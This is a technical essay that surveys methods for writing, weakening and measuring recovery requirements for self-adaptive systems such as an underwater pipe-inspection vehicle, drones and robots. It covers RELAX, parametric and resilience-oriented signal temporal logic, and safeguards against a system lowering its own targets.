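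In *RELAX*, Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues object to listing alternatives for much the same reason: a system can then adapt only in ways its designers listed. RELAX is a language for requirements that keeps the usual "shall" sentences and adds phrases that mark where a requirement may be relaxed. An action may happen "as early as possible" or "as late as possible". A count may be "as many as possible" or "as few as possible", and a quantity or frequency may be "as close as possible to" a stated value.

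The engineer first asks of each requirement whether it must always hold. If so, it is an *invariant*, and nobody may relax it. For a requirement that can bend, the engineer also declares four things:

- ENV, the properties of the environment that matter to the requirement;
- MON, what the system's sensors can observe;
- REL, how to work out the first from the second;
- DEP, which other requirements the relaxation helps or harms.

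ENV and MON are separate because a system often cannot observe what it needs to know. An aircraft with only direction-finding equipment, for example, has to calculate its position from the distances it measures to known waypoints, and REL is that calculation.

Whittle and colleagues' introductory example is an office that keeps the contact lists on Alice's phones and computer in step. Before relaxing, the requirement amounts to this:

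> Synchronisation shall start when Alice comes in, and again every 30 minutes.

A broken network link makes that impossible, so they relax it:

> Synchronisation shall start *as early as possible after* Alice comes in, and repeat at intervals *as close as possible to* 30 minutes.
> ENV: Alice's location; the interval between synchronisations.
> MON: motion sensors; network sensors.
> REL: the motion sensors give her location, and the network sensors give the interval.

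If the network fails just before a synchronisation is due and returns ten minutes later, the office cannot meet the original requirement. Under the relaxed requirement, it should synchronise as soon as the network is back.

RELAX gets its exact meaning from fuzzy logic. A *fuzzy set* contains a number to some degree between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains it or doesn't. Whittle and colleagues draw "roughly 2" as a fuzzy set that fully contains 2. The degree of membership falls in a straight line to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5, so 1.75 belongs to degree 0.5. "As close as possible to 30 minutes" has a similar shape that peaks at 30. A longer version of the paper, by Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues (2010), applies the same idea to a refrigerator that must detect as many food packages as possible. If it detects eight out of ten, the degree of membership is a little below 1.

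A requirement that an event happen "as early as possible" is satisfied to degree 1 if there is no delay. The degree falls towards 0 as the delay grows, but never reaches it. Whittle and colleagues acknowledge that this technically allows the event to happen at any later time. If the underwater vehicle had to regain sight of the pipe "as early as possible", it would still satisfy the requirement to a tiny degree after an hour.

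An engineer could prevent this by setting a minimum degree, but the 2010 paper deliberately leaves out the thresholds at which a system should start to adapt, on the grounds that they belong to design. It also reports no tools for analysing RELAX requirements and no independent use by industry at that time. RELAX seems most useful early on, when a team using it has to decide which requirements may be relaxed and whether the sensors can detect when they need to be. The buyer would still need numbers for an acceptance test.

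### Finding out what a concession buys

*Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) supplies numbers of this kind at the design stage. *Partial compliance* means meeting a desirable requirement as far as circumstances allow. The paper's example is a household robot that must reach a person with memory loss, who wanders unpredictably around a floor of seven by seven squares. The robot should move slowly but also arrive quickly, and these aims conflict. Combining six speed limits with ten time limits gives 60 specifications, which form a lattice from the strictest (lowest speed limit, shortest time limit) to the weakest.

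For each specification, a program called a probabilistic model checker computes the robot's chance of success, assuming it chooses the best available actions from the worst starting position. The designer sets an acceptable chance and looks for the least weakened specifications that reach it. No battery level gave the robot an acceptable chance of meeting the strictest specification. With more than 5 units of charge, the least weakened options were a speed limit of 4 with a time limit of 4, a speed of 3 with a time of 5, or a speed of 2 with a time of 6. None of these is weaker than the others, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Morse and colleagues prefer the slowest for safety.

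Such an analysis can also reveal a "cliff edge", a speed limit above which success is almost certain, so raising it further gains little. A designer would want to know where that edge is before promising anything just below it. But the probabilities are only as accurate as the model of the person's wandering, and Morse and colleagues note that choosing realistic values for that model may be difficult.

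### Replacing constants with parameters

Chu and Garlan move the choice to the vehicle itself. They start from requirements in signal temporal logic and replace the constants with parameters, which gives *parametric* STL. The deadline for regaining sight of the pipe becomes $\tau$ and the required thrust becomes $p$:

$$\text{visibility} < 20 \;\rightarrow\; \lozenge_{[0,\tau]}\,(\text{distance} < 10) \qquad\qquad \square_{[0,1]}\,(\text{thrust} > p)$$

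The designers set both ends of the range for each parameter. The *optimal requirement*, $\tau = 5$ seconds and $p = 100$ newtons, is the level beyond which better performance has no extra value. The *minimal requirement*, $\tau = 15$ seconds and $p = 50$ newtons, is the level below which the people who depend on the vehicle would find its behaviour unacceptable. Requirement weakening moves a parameter towards its minimal value. One requirement is weaker than another if it accepts every behaviour that the other accepts and some that the other rejects. For example, a 15-second deadline accepts every recovery that meets a 5-second deadline, and also accepts a recovery in nine seconds.

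A longer deadline lets the vehicle descend more slowly to avoid damage, or wait for the water to clear. A lower thrust requirement lets it switch some thrusters off. Chu and Garlan's software determines in four steps how far to relax the requirements.

1. A detector watches for events that the designers have listed, such as a drop in visibility or a failed thruster. In principle, the vehicle should weaken a requirement when the environment can defeat every possible response. Checking that continuously would take too much computing, so the listed events stand in for it.
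2. A model of the environment predicts where each possible sequence of actions would take the vehicle.
3. An optimiser chooses the parameters and the actions together. It looks for the smallest weakening that the predicted behaviour can satisfy, without going below the floor.
4. When conditions improve, the optimiser runs the other way and strengthens the requirement as much as it can, up to the ceiling.

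The optimiser solves a mixed-integer linear program, a search for the best values under linear constraints where some values must be whole numbers. It compares weakenings by size, which is the robustness value of the weaker requirement minus that of the original for the same behaviour. The earlier thrust readings of 110 and 80 newtons score −20 against the original 100 newtons and 10 against a weakened 70, so that weakening has size 30. A threshold just under 80 newtons would also be satisfied, with a size just over 20, so the optimiser would not lower the threshold to 70, let alone to 50.

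The deadline works less neatly, because its robustness is measured in metres rather than seconds. Suppose silt cuts visibility to 12 metres while the vehicle is 17 metres from the pipe, and the vehicle can dive safely at 0.8 metres per second (illustrative figures). After five seconds, the original deadline, it is 13 metres from the pipe. That is 3 metres too far away, so its robustness is −3. After nine seconds it is 9.8 metres away, so a nine-second deadline would give a robustness of 0.2 and a weakening of 3.2 metres. If the vehicle kept diving, a 15-second deadline would give a robustness of 5 and a weakening of 8 metres, so the optimiser would pick nine seconds.

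But if the vehicle levels off at 9.8 metres, its closest approach within 15 seconds is the same as within nine, so both deadlines count as equally small weakenings. An engineer who cares about the deadline itself should add a rule for choosing the shorter one.

The thrust example has a different gap. Chu and Garlan give the same purpose, finishing the mission on time, for both the original 100 newtons and the weakened 50. In an illustrative calculation where drag grows with the square of speed, half the thrust gives about 71% of the speed, so a six-hour inspection takes nearly eight and a half hours. Either the vehicle never needed 100 newtons to finish on time, or the weakened requirement allows the mission to finish late without limiting the delay. Setting the limit in hours would be safer, since the operator cares about how long the mission takes.

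### The experiment with the underwater vehicle

Chu and Garlan compared their method with TOMASys, an existing framework for self-adaptive systems. Both controlled the simulated vehicle in 100 randomly generated scenarios, which varied the time of each failure, the visibility, the number of usable thrusters and the positions of the vehicle and pipe. TOMASys responds with actions fixed at design time, such as diving a set distance when the vehicle loses the pipe.

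The main score added up the robustness value of the minimal requirement from the start of each disturbance until the vehicle met the optimal requirement again or the simulation ended. The new method beat TOMASys by 26.9 on visibility, with about twice its score, and by 24.3 on thrust. It also inspected more pipe, averaging 86.10 metres against 49.63.

The length of pipe is the more convincing result because it came with the simulator and measures something an operator would pay for, while the main score uses the same kind of robustness value that the optimiser works with. The length varied more between scenarios under the new method, with a standard deviation of 36.68 metres against 23.30, but the spread was slightly smaller relative to the average, at 43% against 47%.

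It is less clear that weakening the requirements caused the gain. Chu and Garlan credit both the ability to adjust requirements and the ability to plan actions with a model, and TOMASys had neither in this form. Testing a third vehicle that planned with the same model but kept its five-second deadline would have separated their effects. The model was also deterministic and left out currents, which can push a real vehicle off its predicted path.

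The method added 0.35 seconds of computing to each control cycle on average. The controller ran every 0.5 seconds, and Chu and Garlan noticed no delays. But they used a desktop computer with a six-core processor. An onboard computer that took 50% longer would overrun the cycle.

In under 2% of adaptation cycles, the optimiser found no solution. Chu and Garlan also say that the method does not suit non-negotiable safety requirements, such as avoiding collisions. The vehicle's deadline for seeing the pipe may be relaxed, but its 1-metre minimum distance from the pipe should not be.

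### Weakening a deadline before the system is built

*Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening* (Andrew, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) helps engineers find out in advance which deadline a damaged system could still meet. In its example, a lift should arrive within 30 seconds of a call. If the main motor fails and a weaker backup takes over, the shortest deadline the lift can guarantee may be 60 seconds. The paper expresses such requirements in metric temporal logic, which has time windows like STL's but uses true-or-false statements instead of measured quantities.

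Their algorithm takes the requirement and a model of the degraded system, then uses a model checker to search for a *counterexample*, a possible run of the system that breaks the requirement. The algorithm extends the deadline just enough to accept that run, and the search repeats. It stops when the checker finds no counterexample, or when no deadline could be long enough. Andrew and colleagues prove that the resulting deadline is the shortest that holds for the model. Because they rank the deadlines directly, they avoid the tie between nine and 15 seconds.

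Andrew and colleagues tried the algorithm on a model of a robot that leaves its resting place, looks for food, carries it home and rests again. The robot was supposed to return within 3 time units. In the first counterexample, it alternated forever between scanning for food and moving towards it, so no deadline could be guaranteed. They had left the battery out of the model. Once they added one, with a rule that sends the robot home when the charge runs low, the algorithm reached a deadline of 20 time units after four rounds. In both cases, an ordinary model checker would have reported only that the robot could miss the original deadline.

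To see how often the method would apply, they examined 419 requirements from eight case studies, including a drone and a lung ventilator. They could weaken 124 of them this way, about 30%. Many of the others have no finite time limit to adjust. A requirement that something happen "eventually" has no deadline to extend, and weakening a safety rule that must always hold would be inappropriate.

The ventilator example shows the limits of weakening a requirement. Regulations require the ventilator to run for 120 minutes after a power failure. Andrew and colleagues consider a degraded ventilator that can run for only 90 minutes. Hospital staff could plan around the shorter time if they knew about it, but the ventilator would still not comply with the regulations.

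### Weakening the assumptions as well

A system may also fall short because its designers were wrong about the environment. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) studies this case for controllers that a computer constructs from a specification, like the warehouse robot's. GR(1), short for Generalised Reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted form of temporal logic, simple enough for a computer to construct the controller efficiently. A GR(1) specification consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. As with the robot, the guarantees lapse when the environment breaks an assumption.

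Georgescu and colleagues illustrate the repair with a pump in a coal mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together, but one day they do. The crude repair is to delete the false assumption, but then no controller can satisfy both rules, so the designers must also delete one of them. The resulting controller runs the pump continuously if they delete the methane rule and never runs it if they delete the water rule.

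Weakening a rule is better than deleting it. For example, the rule "Run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane" keeps the mine safe from explosion and still drains it most of the time. The algorithm of Georgescu and colleagues searches for such edits, which can add a condition to the "if" part of a rule, add an alternative to the "then" part, or replace "now" with "eventually". It edits the broken assumption first, and changes the guarantees only if no controller can satisfy them otherwise.

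Sometimes the first step is enough. In another example, a component on a chip grants two devices access to a shared channel, and its designers assumed that nobody would lock the channel. An earlier repair method dropped both that assumption and the guarantee that no device gets access during a lock. Georgescu and colleagues instead weaken the assumption to say that the channel always eventually unlocks, which preserves all four guarantees. Across five case studies, their algorithm always found a better repair than deletion, and it kept every original guarantee.

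That result should be read carefully, because a pump cannot be on and off at once. If both of the mine's rules stay unchanged, the repaired assumption must still exclude high water with methane wherever the controller cannot avoid it, and that combination has already occurred once when the designers assumed it would not. Georgescu and colleagues prefer to keep assumptions as strong as possible, and they acknowledge that this appears to contradict the usual view that a robust system should assume little. For a mine, the weaker rule with fewer assumptions seems safer.

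The search is also slow. The algorithm examined 4,571 specifications for the pump, which had three assumptions and three guarantees. Georgescu and colleagues therefore recommend preparing repairs in advance, which is possible only for failures that engineers can foresee.

### When a system can lower its own target

One objection is that a system allowed to lower its own target can always report success. If the underwater vehicle takes 40 seconds to find the pipe, it can change the deadline to 40 seconds and record a pass. Georgescu and colleagues' formal definition of a repair has the same problem, because replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" satisfies it, even though the system then no longer has to do anything.

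Choosing the smallest possible weakening of the requirement helps, but the system uses its own model to judge what is possible. A vehicle that mistakes the drag of a net for weak thrusters may lower its performance target, when the operator would much rather be told that something is wrong.

A floor that nobody may weaken rules out the worst abuse. If the floor is recovery within 15 seconds, a 40-second recovery is a failure, whatever the software does. Chu and Garlan's minimal requirement sets a floor for each number, while RELAX's invariants are whole requirements that must always hold. *Automation of fault-tolerant graceful degradation* similarly presents a method for constructing degraded programs guaranteed to satisfy a chosen subset of the specification, such as the critical requirements.

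However, the floor has to stay where the buyer set it. When the optimiser finds no solution in a cycle, one of Chu and Garlan's suggestions is to widen the range of available requirements, which could mean lowering the floor. That may be reasonable during design, but in service the same objection would apply again. A floor also applies to each event separately. In an illustrative two-hour dive, a vehicle that loses the pipe 60 times and takes 15 seconds to find it each time would miss 15 minutes of pipe without ever violating the floor. Under the original deadline, it could have missed at most five minutes.

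Ranking requirements by priority prevents a different abuse, in which the system gives up whichever requirement is easiest to give up. In the mine, ranking the methane rule above the water rule means the system should relax the water rule first. Georgescu and colleagues leave such a ranking to future work. They warn that a large industrial system has many guarantees, and that the people who would have to rank them may not know enough about the details.

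Ranking requirements alone also doesn't limit how far performance on the lower-ranked one may fall. If seeing the pipe always outranks finishing on time, a vehicle could hover over one clear stretch for the whole dive. Each ranked requirement therefore needs its own minimum acceptable level.

Neither a floor nor an order stops the system from staying degraded permanently, so the requirement also needs a time limit. Both versions of RELAX describe a smart home that monitors how much an elderly woman, Mary, drinks. In the first, the home may fall short for a while but must ensure a minimum intake "eventually", which sets no deadline. In the 2010 version, it must ensure the minimum before bedtime, so if Mary drinks too little that day, the home has failed the requirement by that evening.

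For the vehicle, "return to the five-second deadline within ten minutes" would be a poor limit, because the software could restore the deadline for one second and then weaken it again. Capping the total time under a weaker deadline, for example at ten minutes in any hour, would avoid this, as would requiring each recovery to last a minimum time. The engineer also has to specify what the vehicle does when the time runs out, such as stop or surface.

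The remaining safeguard is to record each weakening, with the time, the old and new values and the sensor reading that prompted it. This answers the objection most directly, as long as the vehicle's results are also always scored against the original requirement. In the earlier example, the nine-second recovery scores 0.2 against the weakened deadline and −3 against the original. The software can use the first score to check whether it is meeting its current target, while the operator can use the second to see how much the silt reduced performance. Chu and Garlan scored both systems against a minimal requirement fixed beforehand, so neither could improve its result by lowering its own target during a run.

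With all four safeguards, the permission to degrade might read as follows (the figures other than the two deadlines are illustrative):

> While visibility is below 10 metres, the vehicle may take up to 15 seconds instead of five to regain sight of the pipe. This extension may apply for no more than ten minutes in any hour. The vehicle shall not come within 1 metre of the pipe to meet either deadline. If the ten minutes run out, it shall surface. It shall log every extension with the visibility reading that prompted it, and report every recovery time against the five-second deadline.

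Whether the extension applies still depends on the vehicle's own sensor. Dirt on the lens can look like silt, so a vehicle with a dirty lens would get ten extra minutes an hour in clear water. The log would show a low reading each time, so the buyer would need an independent measurement of visibility to catch the mistake.

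## How can a requirement say how soon, and for how long, the system must recover?

The five-second rule sets a deadline for finding the pipe again, but no minimum time for keeping it in view. A hypothetical vehicle could satisfy the rule by filming the pipe for a tenth of a second in every five and silt the other 98% of the time. A recovery requirement therefore needs both of the limits introduced earlier, $\alpha$ for recoverability and $\beta$ for durability. The obvious ways of writing such a requirement in signal temporal logic (STL) don't quite work.

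### Three formulas that fall short

Let $\varphi$ be the property that should hold, such as "the pipe is in view". Chen and colleagues reject each of the standard patterns as a definition of resilience.

The requirement "always $\varphi$" forbids every violation of $\varphi$, however brief. For example, a self-driving car may be required to always stay in its lane. If a neighbouring vehicle crowds it, the car may have to cross the line for a moment, which violates the requirement just as leaving the road for good would.

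"Eventually $\varphi$", with a window of $[0,\alpha]$, sets a deadline for recovery, but the system can meet it by satisfying $\varphi$ for a single instant. The five-second rule follows a pattern that adds a trigger, so that every violation must be followed by $\varphi$ within the deadline. A single instant of $\varphi$ is still enough to satisfy this pattern, as the example of the glimpsing vehicle shows.

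"Eventually stable" combines the two:

$$\lozenge_{[0,\alpha]}\,\square_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi$$

The formula is true if the property $\varphi$ becomes true at some moment within $\alpha$ and then holds for a duration $\beta$. (The round bracket means that $\varphi$ may fail again exactly when $\beta$ runs out.) Chen and colleagues object that a recording may contain several recoveries, and the formula doesn't determine which of them to measure. For example, suppose $\alpha = 4$ seconds and $\beta = 3$ seconds, and the vehicle sees the pipe after one second, loses it after two, and finds it for good after four. The formula is true, but it leaves open whether the vehicle recovered in one second or in four.

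### False until true, then true for long enough

Chen and colleagues remove the ambiguity with "until":

$$R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi) \;\equiv\; \neg\varphi\;\,\mathcal{U}_{[0,\alpha]}\;\,\square_{[0,\beta)}\,\varphi$$

The property $\varphi$ stays false until some moment within $\alpha$, then becomes true and stays true for $\beta$. Because $\varphi$ must be false until that moment, only the first recovery can count. If $\varphi$ already holds at the start, it only has to stay true for $\beta$.

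They call formulas built from such pieces *STL-based resiliency specifications*. Each piece also has a value, which is a pair of numbers:

$$(\alpha - t_{\text{rec}},\;\; t_{\text{dur}} - \beta)$$

Here $t_{\text{rec}}$ is the time until $\varphi$ first holds, and $t_{\text{dur}}$ is how long it then keeps holding. The left number is the time to spare before the deadline, and the right number is how much longer the recovery lasts than the required minimum. A negative number means the system did not meet that requirement.

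As an example, let the property be $2 \le y \le 4$, with $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 3$, and let a sensor record these values of $y$ at steps 0 to 8:

$$5,\;5,\;5,\;3,\;3,\;3,\;3,\;3,\;5$$

The value is out of range at steps 0, 1 and 2 and comes back at step 3, so recovery takes 3 steps. It stays in range through step 7 and leaves at step 8, so the system stays recovered for 5 steps. The pair is $(4-3,\;5-3) = (1, 2)$. The system recovers one step early and stays recovered two steps longer than it has to, so it meets the requirement.

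If only the first recovery counts, a brief early recovery can make a system fail. The vehicle that glimpsed the pipe after one second and found it for good after four saw more of the pipe than a vehicle that saw nothing until the fourth second. Yet the first vehicle fails, with a pair of $(3,-2)$, because its first recovery lasted only one second, while the second vehicle passes. An engineer who doesn't mind flicker could use "eventually stable" instead and measure the first recovery that lasts for $\beta$. Another option is to build a short minimum into the property, so that the pipe counts as in view only after it has stayed in view for, say, half a second.

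### Ranking recoveries

When two systems are compared, neither may be better in both speed and duration of recovery. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a system with the pair $(3,3)$ recovers sooner than one with $(2,5)$ but stays recovered for less time. They choose not to weigh speed against duration, so a formula that combines several recoveries can have a set of pairs as its value.

The usual way to compare such pairs is *Pareto ordering*, in which one pair beats another if it is at least as good on both numbers and better on at least one. Under that ordering, $(-2,3)$ and $(1,1)$ are also incomparable, since $(1,1)$ is better on recovery time and $(-2,3)$ is better on duration. But a buyer would prefer the system with $(1,1)$, because it met both limits, while the one with $(-2,3)$ recovered two steps too late.

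Chen and colleagues therefore compare the signs of the numbers before their sizes. Each positive number counts as 1, each negative number as −1 and zero as 0, and the pair with the higher total ranks higher. For example, $(1,1)$ totals 2 and $(-2,3)$ totals 0, so $(1,1)$ ranks higher. They use Pareto ordering only if the totals are equal.

This fixes the problem, although it ranks some failures oddly. A system that misses both limits by one step, with $(-1,-1)$, ranks below one that recovers 100 steps late and then stays recovered one step longer than required, with $(-100,1)$. The ordering reliably separates systems that pass from systems that fail. I would be more careful about using it to decide which failing system to repair, because that depends on how much harm lateness does.

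### What "always" in front demands

The formula covers one recovery, but a mission may need many. The natural step is to put "always" in front of it, and Chen and colleagues describe the result as enforcing the requirement for each recovery episode in the window. It actually demands much more, because "always" evaluates the formula at every step, including steps at which nothing is wrong. For the trace above, this gives:

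| Step | $y$ | In range? | Steps until recovery | Steps it then lasts | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | no | 3 | 5 | (1, 2) |
| 1 | 5 | no | 2 | 5 | (2, 2) |
| 2 | 5 | no | 1 | 5 | (3, 2) |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0 | 5 | (4, 2) |
| 4 | 3 | yes | 0 | 4 | (4, 1) |
| 5 | 3 | yes | 0 | 3 | (4, 0) |
| 6 | 3 | yes | 0 | 2 | (4, −1) |
| 7 | 3 | yes | 0 | 1 | (4, −2) |

The value is in range at step 7 but leaves at step 8. A later recovery can't make the formula true at step 7, because "until" allows only violations before the recovery, and step 7 is not a violation. The formula is false at step 7 because the value would have to stay in range at steps 7, 8 and 9, and it is false at step 6 for the same reason. "Always" therefore fails on this trace, even though the one completed recovery met both limits.

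The same thing happens on any trace if $\beta$ is longer than one step. Wherever $\varphi$ holds, it must also hold at the next step, and so on to the end of the window. The system may start in violation of $\varphi$ and recover once, but it may not violate $\varphi$ after that. For the underwater vehicle, the pipe could be out of view when the inspection begins, but once in view it would have to stay there. This is nearly the "always" that Chen and colleagues set out to replace.

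Evaluating the formula only when the property is violated solves this:

$$\square\,\bigl(\neg\varphi \;\rightarrow\; R_{\alpha,\beta}(\varphi)\bigr)$$

In the trace, the trigger applies at steps 0, 1 and 2, where the worst pair is $(1,2)$. It applies again at step 8, when a new violation restarts the count of recovery time. The system may now violate $\varphi$ any number of times, as long as it recovers within $\alpha$ each time and each recovery lasts for $\beta$.

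The minimum duration also limits the total time lost. With the earlier limits of 5 and 30 seconds, the vehicle can be without the pipe for at most about 5 seconds in every 35, or roughly 17 minutes in a two-hour dive. The deadline alone sets no useful limit, as we saw in the example of the vehicle that only glimpsed the pipe.

Chen and colleagues do not discuss this triggered version. They consider a trigger only together with "eventually", and point out that this combination specifies no duration. The problem does appear in their worked example, where $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. One of the three worst pairs there, $(1,-1)$, comes from a moment when the property holds but is about to fail. Their language can already express the trigger, because $\varphi$ alone is equivalent to $R_{0,1}(\varphi)$.

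### A drone and a flock

Chen and colleagues tried their formulas on two simulations. In one, a quadrotor drone delivers packages to the roofs of two adjacent buildings in a 130-second flight. Its load makes it unstable, so it climbs in a spiral and repeatedly comes closer than 1.5 metres to a building. They set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 4 seconds to show repeated violations and recoveries.

They scored each rule in two ways, with very different results. For clearance from buildings, they first treated the whole rule, "stay at least 1.5 metres away throughout", as the property that must recover. The rule became true only after the last close approach, 77.3 seconds into the flight, which gives $(-73.3, 48.7)$. They then scored individual moments. In the worst recovery, which began at 8.4 seconds, the drone took 4.25 seconds to regain its clearance and then kept it for 9.8 seconds, which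 gives $(-0.25, 5.8)$. An engineer trying to fix the drone would learn more from the second score, because it identifies a particular approach and how long it lasted.

The drone never rose above its height limit of 120 metres, and the height rule as a whole scored $(4,126)$. But moment by moment, the rule scored $(4,-4)$. The negative number comes from the last instant of the flight, when no recording is left and the duration therefore counts as zero. Chen and colleagues prove that a formula is true if its pairs contain at least one positive number and no negative ones, and false if they contain at least one negative number and no positive ones. A mixed pair such as $(4,-4)$ does not determine whether a compound formula is true.

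The drone also had to hover within a metre of each delivery point. The whole rule for the first delivery scored $(0.1, 45.5)$. The rule for the second became true 0.2 seconds late and scored $(-0.2, 65.05)$. When Chen and colleagues moved the recovery formula inside the second delivery rule, their table listed one pair, $(-0.2, 3.05)$, but their discussion listed two more.

Every pair in that table of moment-by-moment scores misses one of the two limits. Chen and colleagues call the negative values relatively small and conclude that the mission was resilient overall, which seems generous. Some of the negative values, like the one for height, are artefacts of where the recording stops, but if the system were really required to regain clearance within 4 seconds, taking 4.25 seconds would violate that requirement.

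The other simulation follows a flock of 30 birds for 500 seconds. During three 50-second periods, starting at 100, 250 and 400 seconds, random shoves move 20 of the birds by up to 20 metres. The flock should come back together as one connected group within 30 seconds and stay connected for at least 30 seconds.

Measured from 130.2 seconds, during the first disturbance, the flock took 72.7 seconds to reconnect and then stayed connected for 47.2 seconds, which gives the pair $(-42.7, 17.2)$. The formula also contains an "eventually" that allows timing to start up to 60 seconds late, so the birds may have been apart for longer than 72.7 seconds. Chen and colleagues conclude that the flock is resilient to repeated disturbances. This is true in the everyday sense, since the flock kept re-forming, but it took more than twice the time they had specified.

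The flock reconnected at 202.9 seconds and disconnected again at 250.1, just after the next disturbance began. The duration of 47.2 seconds therefore mostly reflects the timing of the disturbances, and the same flock might have stayed connected longer if the next one had come later.

### When the clock starts, and how much calm it needs

A requirement with a minimum duration therefore needs an assumption about the time between disturbances. In *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, Alshammari and Bennis (2026) assume a minimum interval between disturbances for networks of cooperating devices. They show that unless this interval exceeds the recovery deadline plus the minimum duration, no system can be guaranteed to meet the specification. For the underwater vehicle, new silt clouds would have to arrive more than 35 seconds apart. This is stricter than necessary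 if the vehicle can keep the pipe in view through a second cloud, but the buyer and supplier should still agree on who is responsible if clouds arrive more often.

Alshammari and Bennis also split recovery into two stages. The devices must first learn that their surroundings have changed, and then find the best way to act. Each stage has its own deadline and minimum duration, and the deadline for acting starts to run when all the devices know of the change. The time to reach that knowledge is the sum of the times needed to notice that something is wrong, gather enough evidence to tell what it is, and pass the message on.

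A buyer should have the five seconds start when the vehicle loses the pipe. If they started only when the software noticed the loss, a supplier's vehicle could take ten seconds to notice and still have five left to recover. Separate limits for noticing and acting are useful during design because they show which part to improve.

The two stages also involve a trade-off. Devices that revise their beliefs quickly do so on less evidence, so they are wrong more often and have to revise them again. Similarly, a vehicle could "regain" the pipe in one second by accepting the first dark line in the silt, then lose it again when the line turns out to be a shadow.

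They also show that if a system breaks the specification after a disturbance, the failure will appear within the deadline plus the minimum duration. A tester who keeps recording for 35 seconds after each loss of the pipe will therefore see any failure of that recovery, and will avoid the false negative that the drone's height rule produced. Their own simulation is slightly too short for this check. Twelve devices choose among 16 actions, and the best action changes at step 1,400 of 2,500. The limits for knowing and then acting add up to 1,160 steps, but only 1,100 remain, so a run that used its full allowances would end before anyone could confirm that it had passed.

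A recovery limit is sometimes better stated in events than in seconds. *Resilience in labeled real-time automata* (2026) counts the events that follow a fault. In that paper, the system has recovered when everything it could do next is something it could also have done from a state reached without any fault, and an observer could not tell the faulty history from the fault-free one. Counting events suits a machine that works in discrete steps, such as a vehicle allowed three search passes (an illustrative limit) before it must be back on its normal route, but it does not limit how long each pass takes.

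Recovery can also be measured in distance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, rewrite the recovery formula in kilometres and keep the changed ordering. In their example, a solar-powered rover starts in a place too dark to recharge, with enough battery for 9 kilometres. One route reaches a charging spot after 7 kilometres and then stays in the sun for 17. Another reaches one after 8 kilometres and then stays in the sun for 27. If the rover must recharge within 9 kilometres and then have 25 kilometres of sunny route, only the second route qualifies, even though it reaches a charging spot later. If the formula is true, a suitable route exists, but the rover still has to choose it.

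For a pipeline inspection, distance may be closer than time to what the operator wants to limit. A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second misses 10 metres of pipe in five seconds, while one moving at half a metre per second misses 2.5 metres (illustrative figures).

### Planning for recovery

*An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* uses the formula to choose actions, not just to evaluate recordings. At each step, the controller plans a short way ahead, computes every plan whose pair no other plan beats, and picks one of them. It carries out that plan's first action and then plans again. The controller optimises only the first recovery in each plan, so each plan's value is a single pair. Chen and colleagues argue that this is more useful for control than optimising the worst recovery in a window.

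In the lane-keeping study, a car moving at 10 metres per second starts outside its lane. It should return within 1.8 seconds and then stay for at least 2.5. The controller found three best plans:

| Plan | Returns after | Then stays for | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2.0 s | 4.0 s | (−0.2, 1.5) |
| Intermediate | 1.7 s | 0.3 s | (0.1, −2.2) |
| Aggressive | 1.6 s | 0.2 s | (0.2, −2.3) |

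The aggressive plan steers back hard and leaves the lane on the other side. Most drivers would prefer the cautious plan, which misses the deadline by a fifth of a second but then stays in the lane for the rest of its six seconds.

No plan in the table meets both limits. Under the changed ordering, a plan that did would have ranked above all three, so no plan could meet the requirement from that starting position within the planning horizon. This is useful to know before signing a contract, because someone who sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately can easily ask for a combination that the vehicle's steering cannot deliver, even if each value looks reasonable.

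Since the plans are formally tied, the controller needs a rule for choosing between them. Chen and colleagues tried four rules over a full run. Preferring fast recovery gave $(0.3,-2.1)$, and preferring lasting recovery gave $(-0.2,1.5)$. Favouring whichever limit is harder to meet gave $(0,-1.9)$. Picking the pair closest to the ideal gave the same result as preferring lasting recovery, because plans that overshoot tend to have very short durations.

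A second study shows the same conflict between recovering quickly and staying recovered. Two robots must deliver packages to two regions by set deadlines and keep their batteries above a minimum level. They must recover, meaning meet all these obligations, within 25 steps and stay recovered for at least 20. If one robot skips charging and goes straight to its deliveries, the pair recovers after 16 steps but stays recovered for only 15, because the uncharged battery soon runs too low. If that robot charges first, recovery lasts 24 steps but takes 29, which exceeds the limit.

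The controller took 78 milliseconds on average to choose an action for the car, which has a time step of 100 milliseconds. For the two robots, it took 11.5 seconds, which is too slow for many machines. Chen and colleagues suggest speeding this up by training a neural network on the controller's plans.

### Settling time and overshoot

Control engineers measured recovery long before anyone wrote it in temporal logic. The Dagstuhl working group's proposal, as Burton and colleagues report it, combines *settling time*, which is how long a disturbed quantity takes to return to its proper value and stay there, with *overshoot*, which is how far it swings past that value on the way back. To cover hard worst cases, the group also added an acceptable threshold and three measures relative to it: how far performance falls below the threshold, for how long, and the area between the threshold and the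 performance curve.

An illustrative example shows how these differ from the recovery formula. A current pushes the vehicle 3 metres to one side of the pipe, and it should be within 1 metre. Its sideways position in each following second is

$$3,\;\;2,\;\;0.5,\;\;-1.5,\;\;-1.2,\;\;0.4,\;\;0.2,\;\;0.1$$

The vehicle first comes within a metre after 2 seconds, but a second later it has swung out on the other side. It settles after 5 seconds, and the overshoot is 1.5 metres, or 50% of the original displacement. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 3$, the recovery formula gives $(2,-2)$, which shows that the first recovery was quick but didn't last. The overshoot shows why it didn't last, which helps whoever tunes the steering, and the settling time shows when the vehicle recovered for good.

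Settling time also has a weakness, because "stay there" has no time limit. If currents keep pushing the vehicle off course, it may never settle in the strict sense, even if it recovers well each time. The recovery formula instead requires the vehicle to stay there for a minimum duration $\beta$, which a test can confirm. That makes the formula the better choice for a contract, while settling time and overshoot are more useful for diagnosis.

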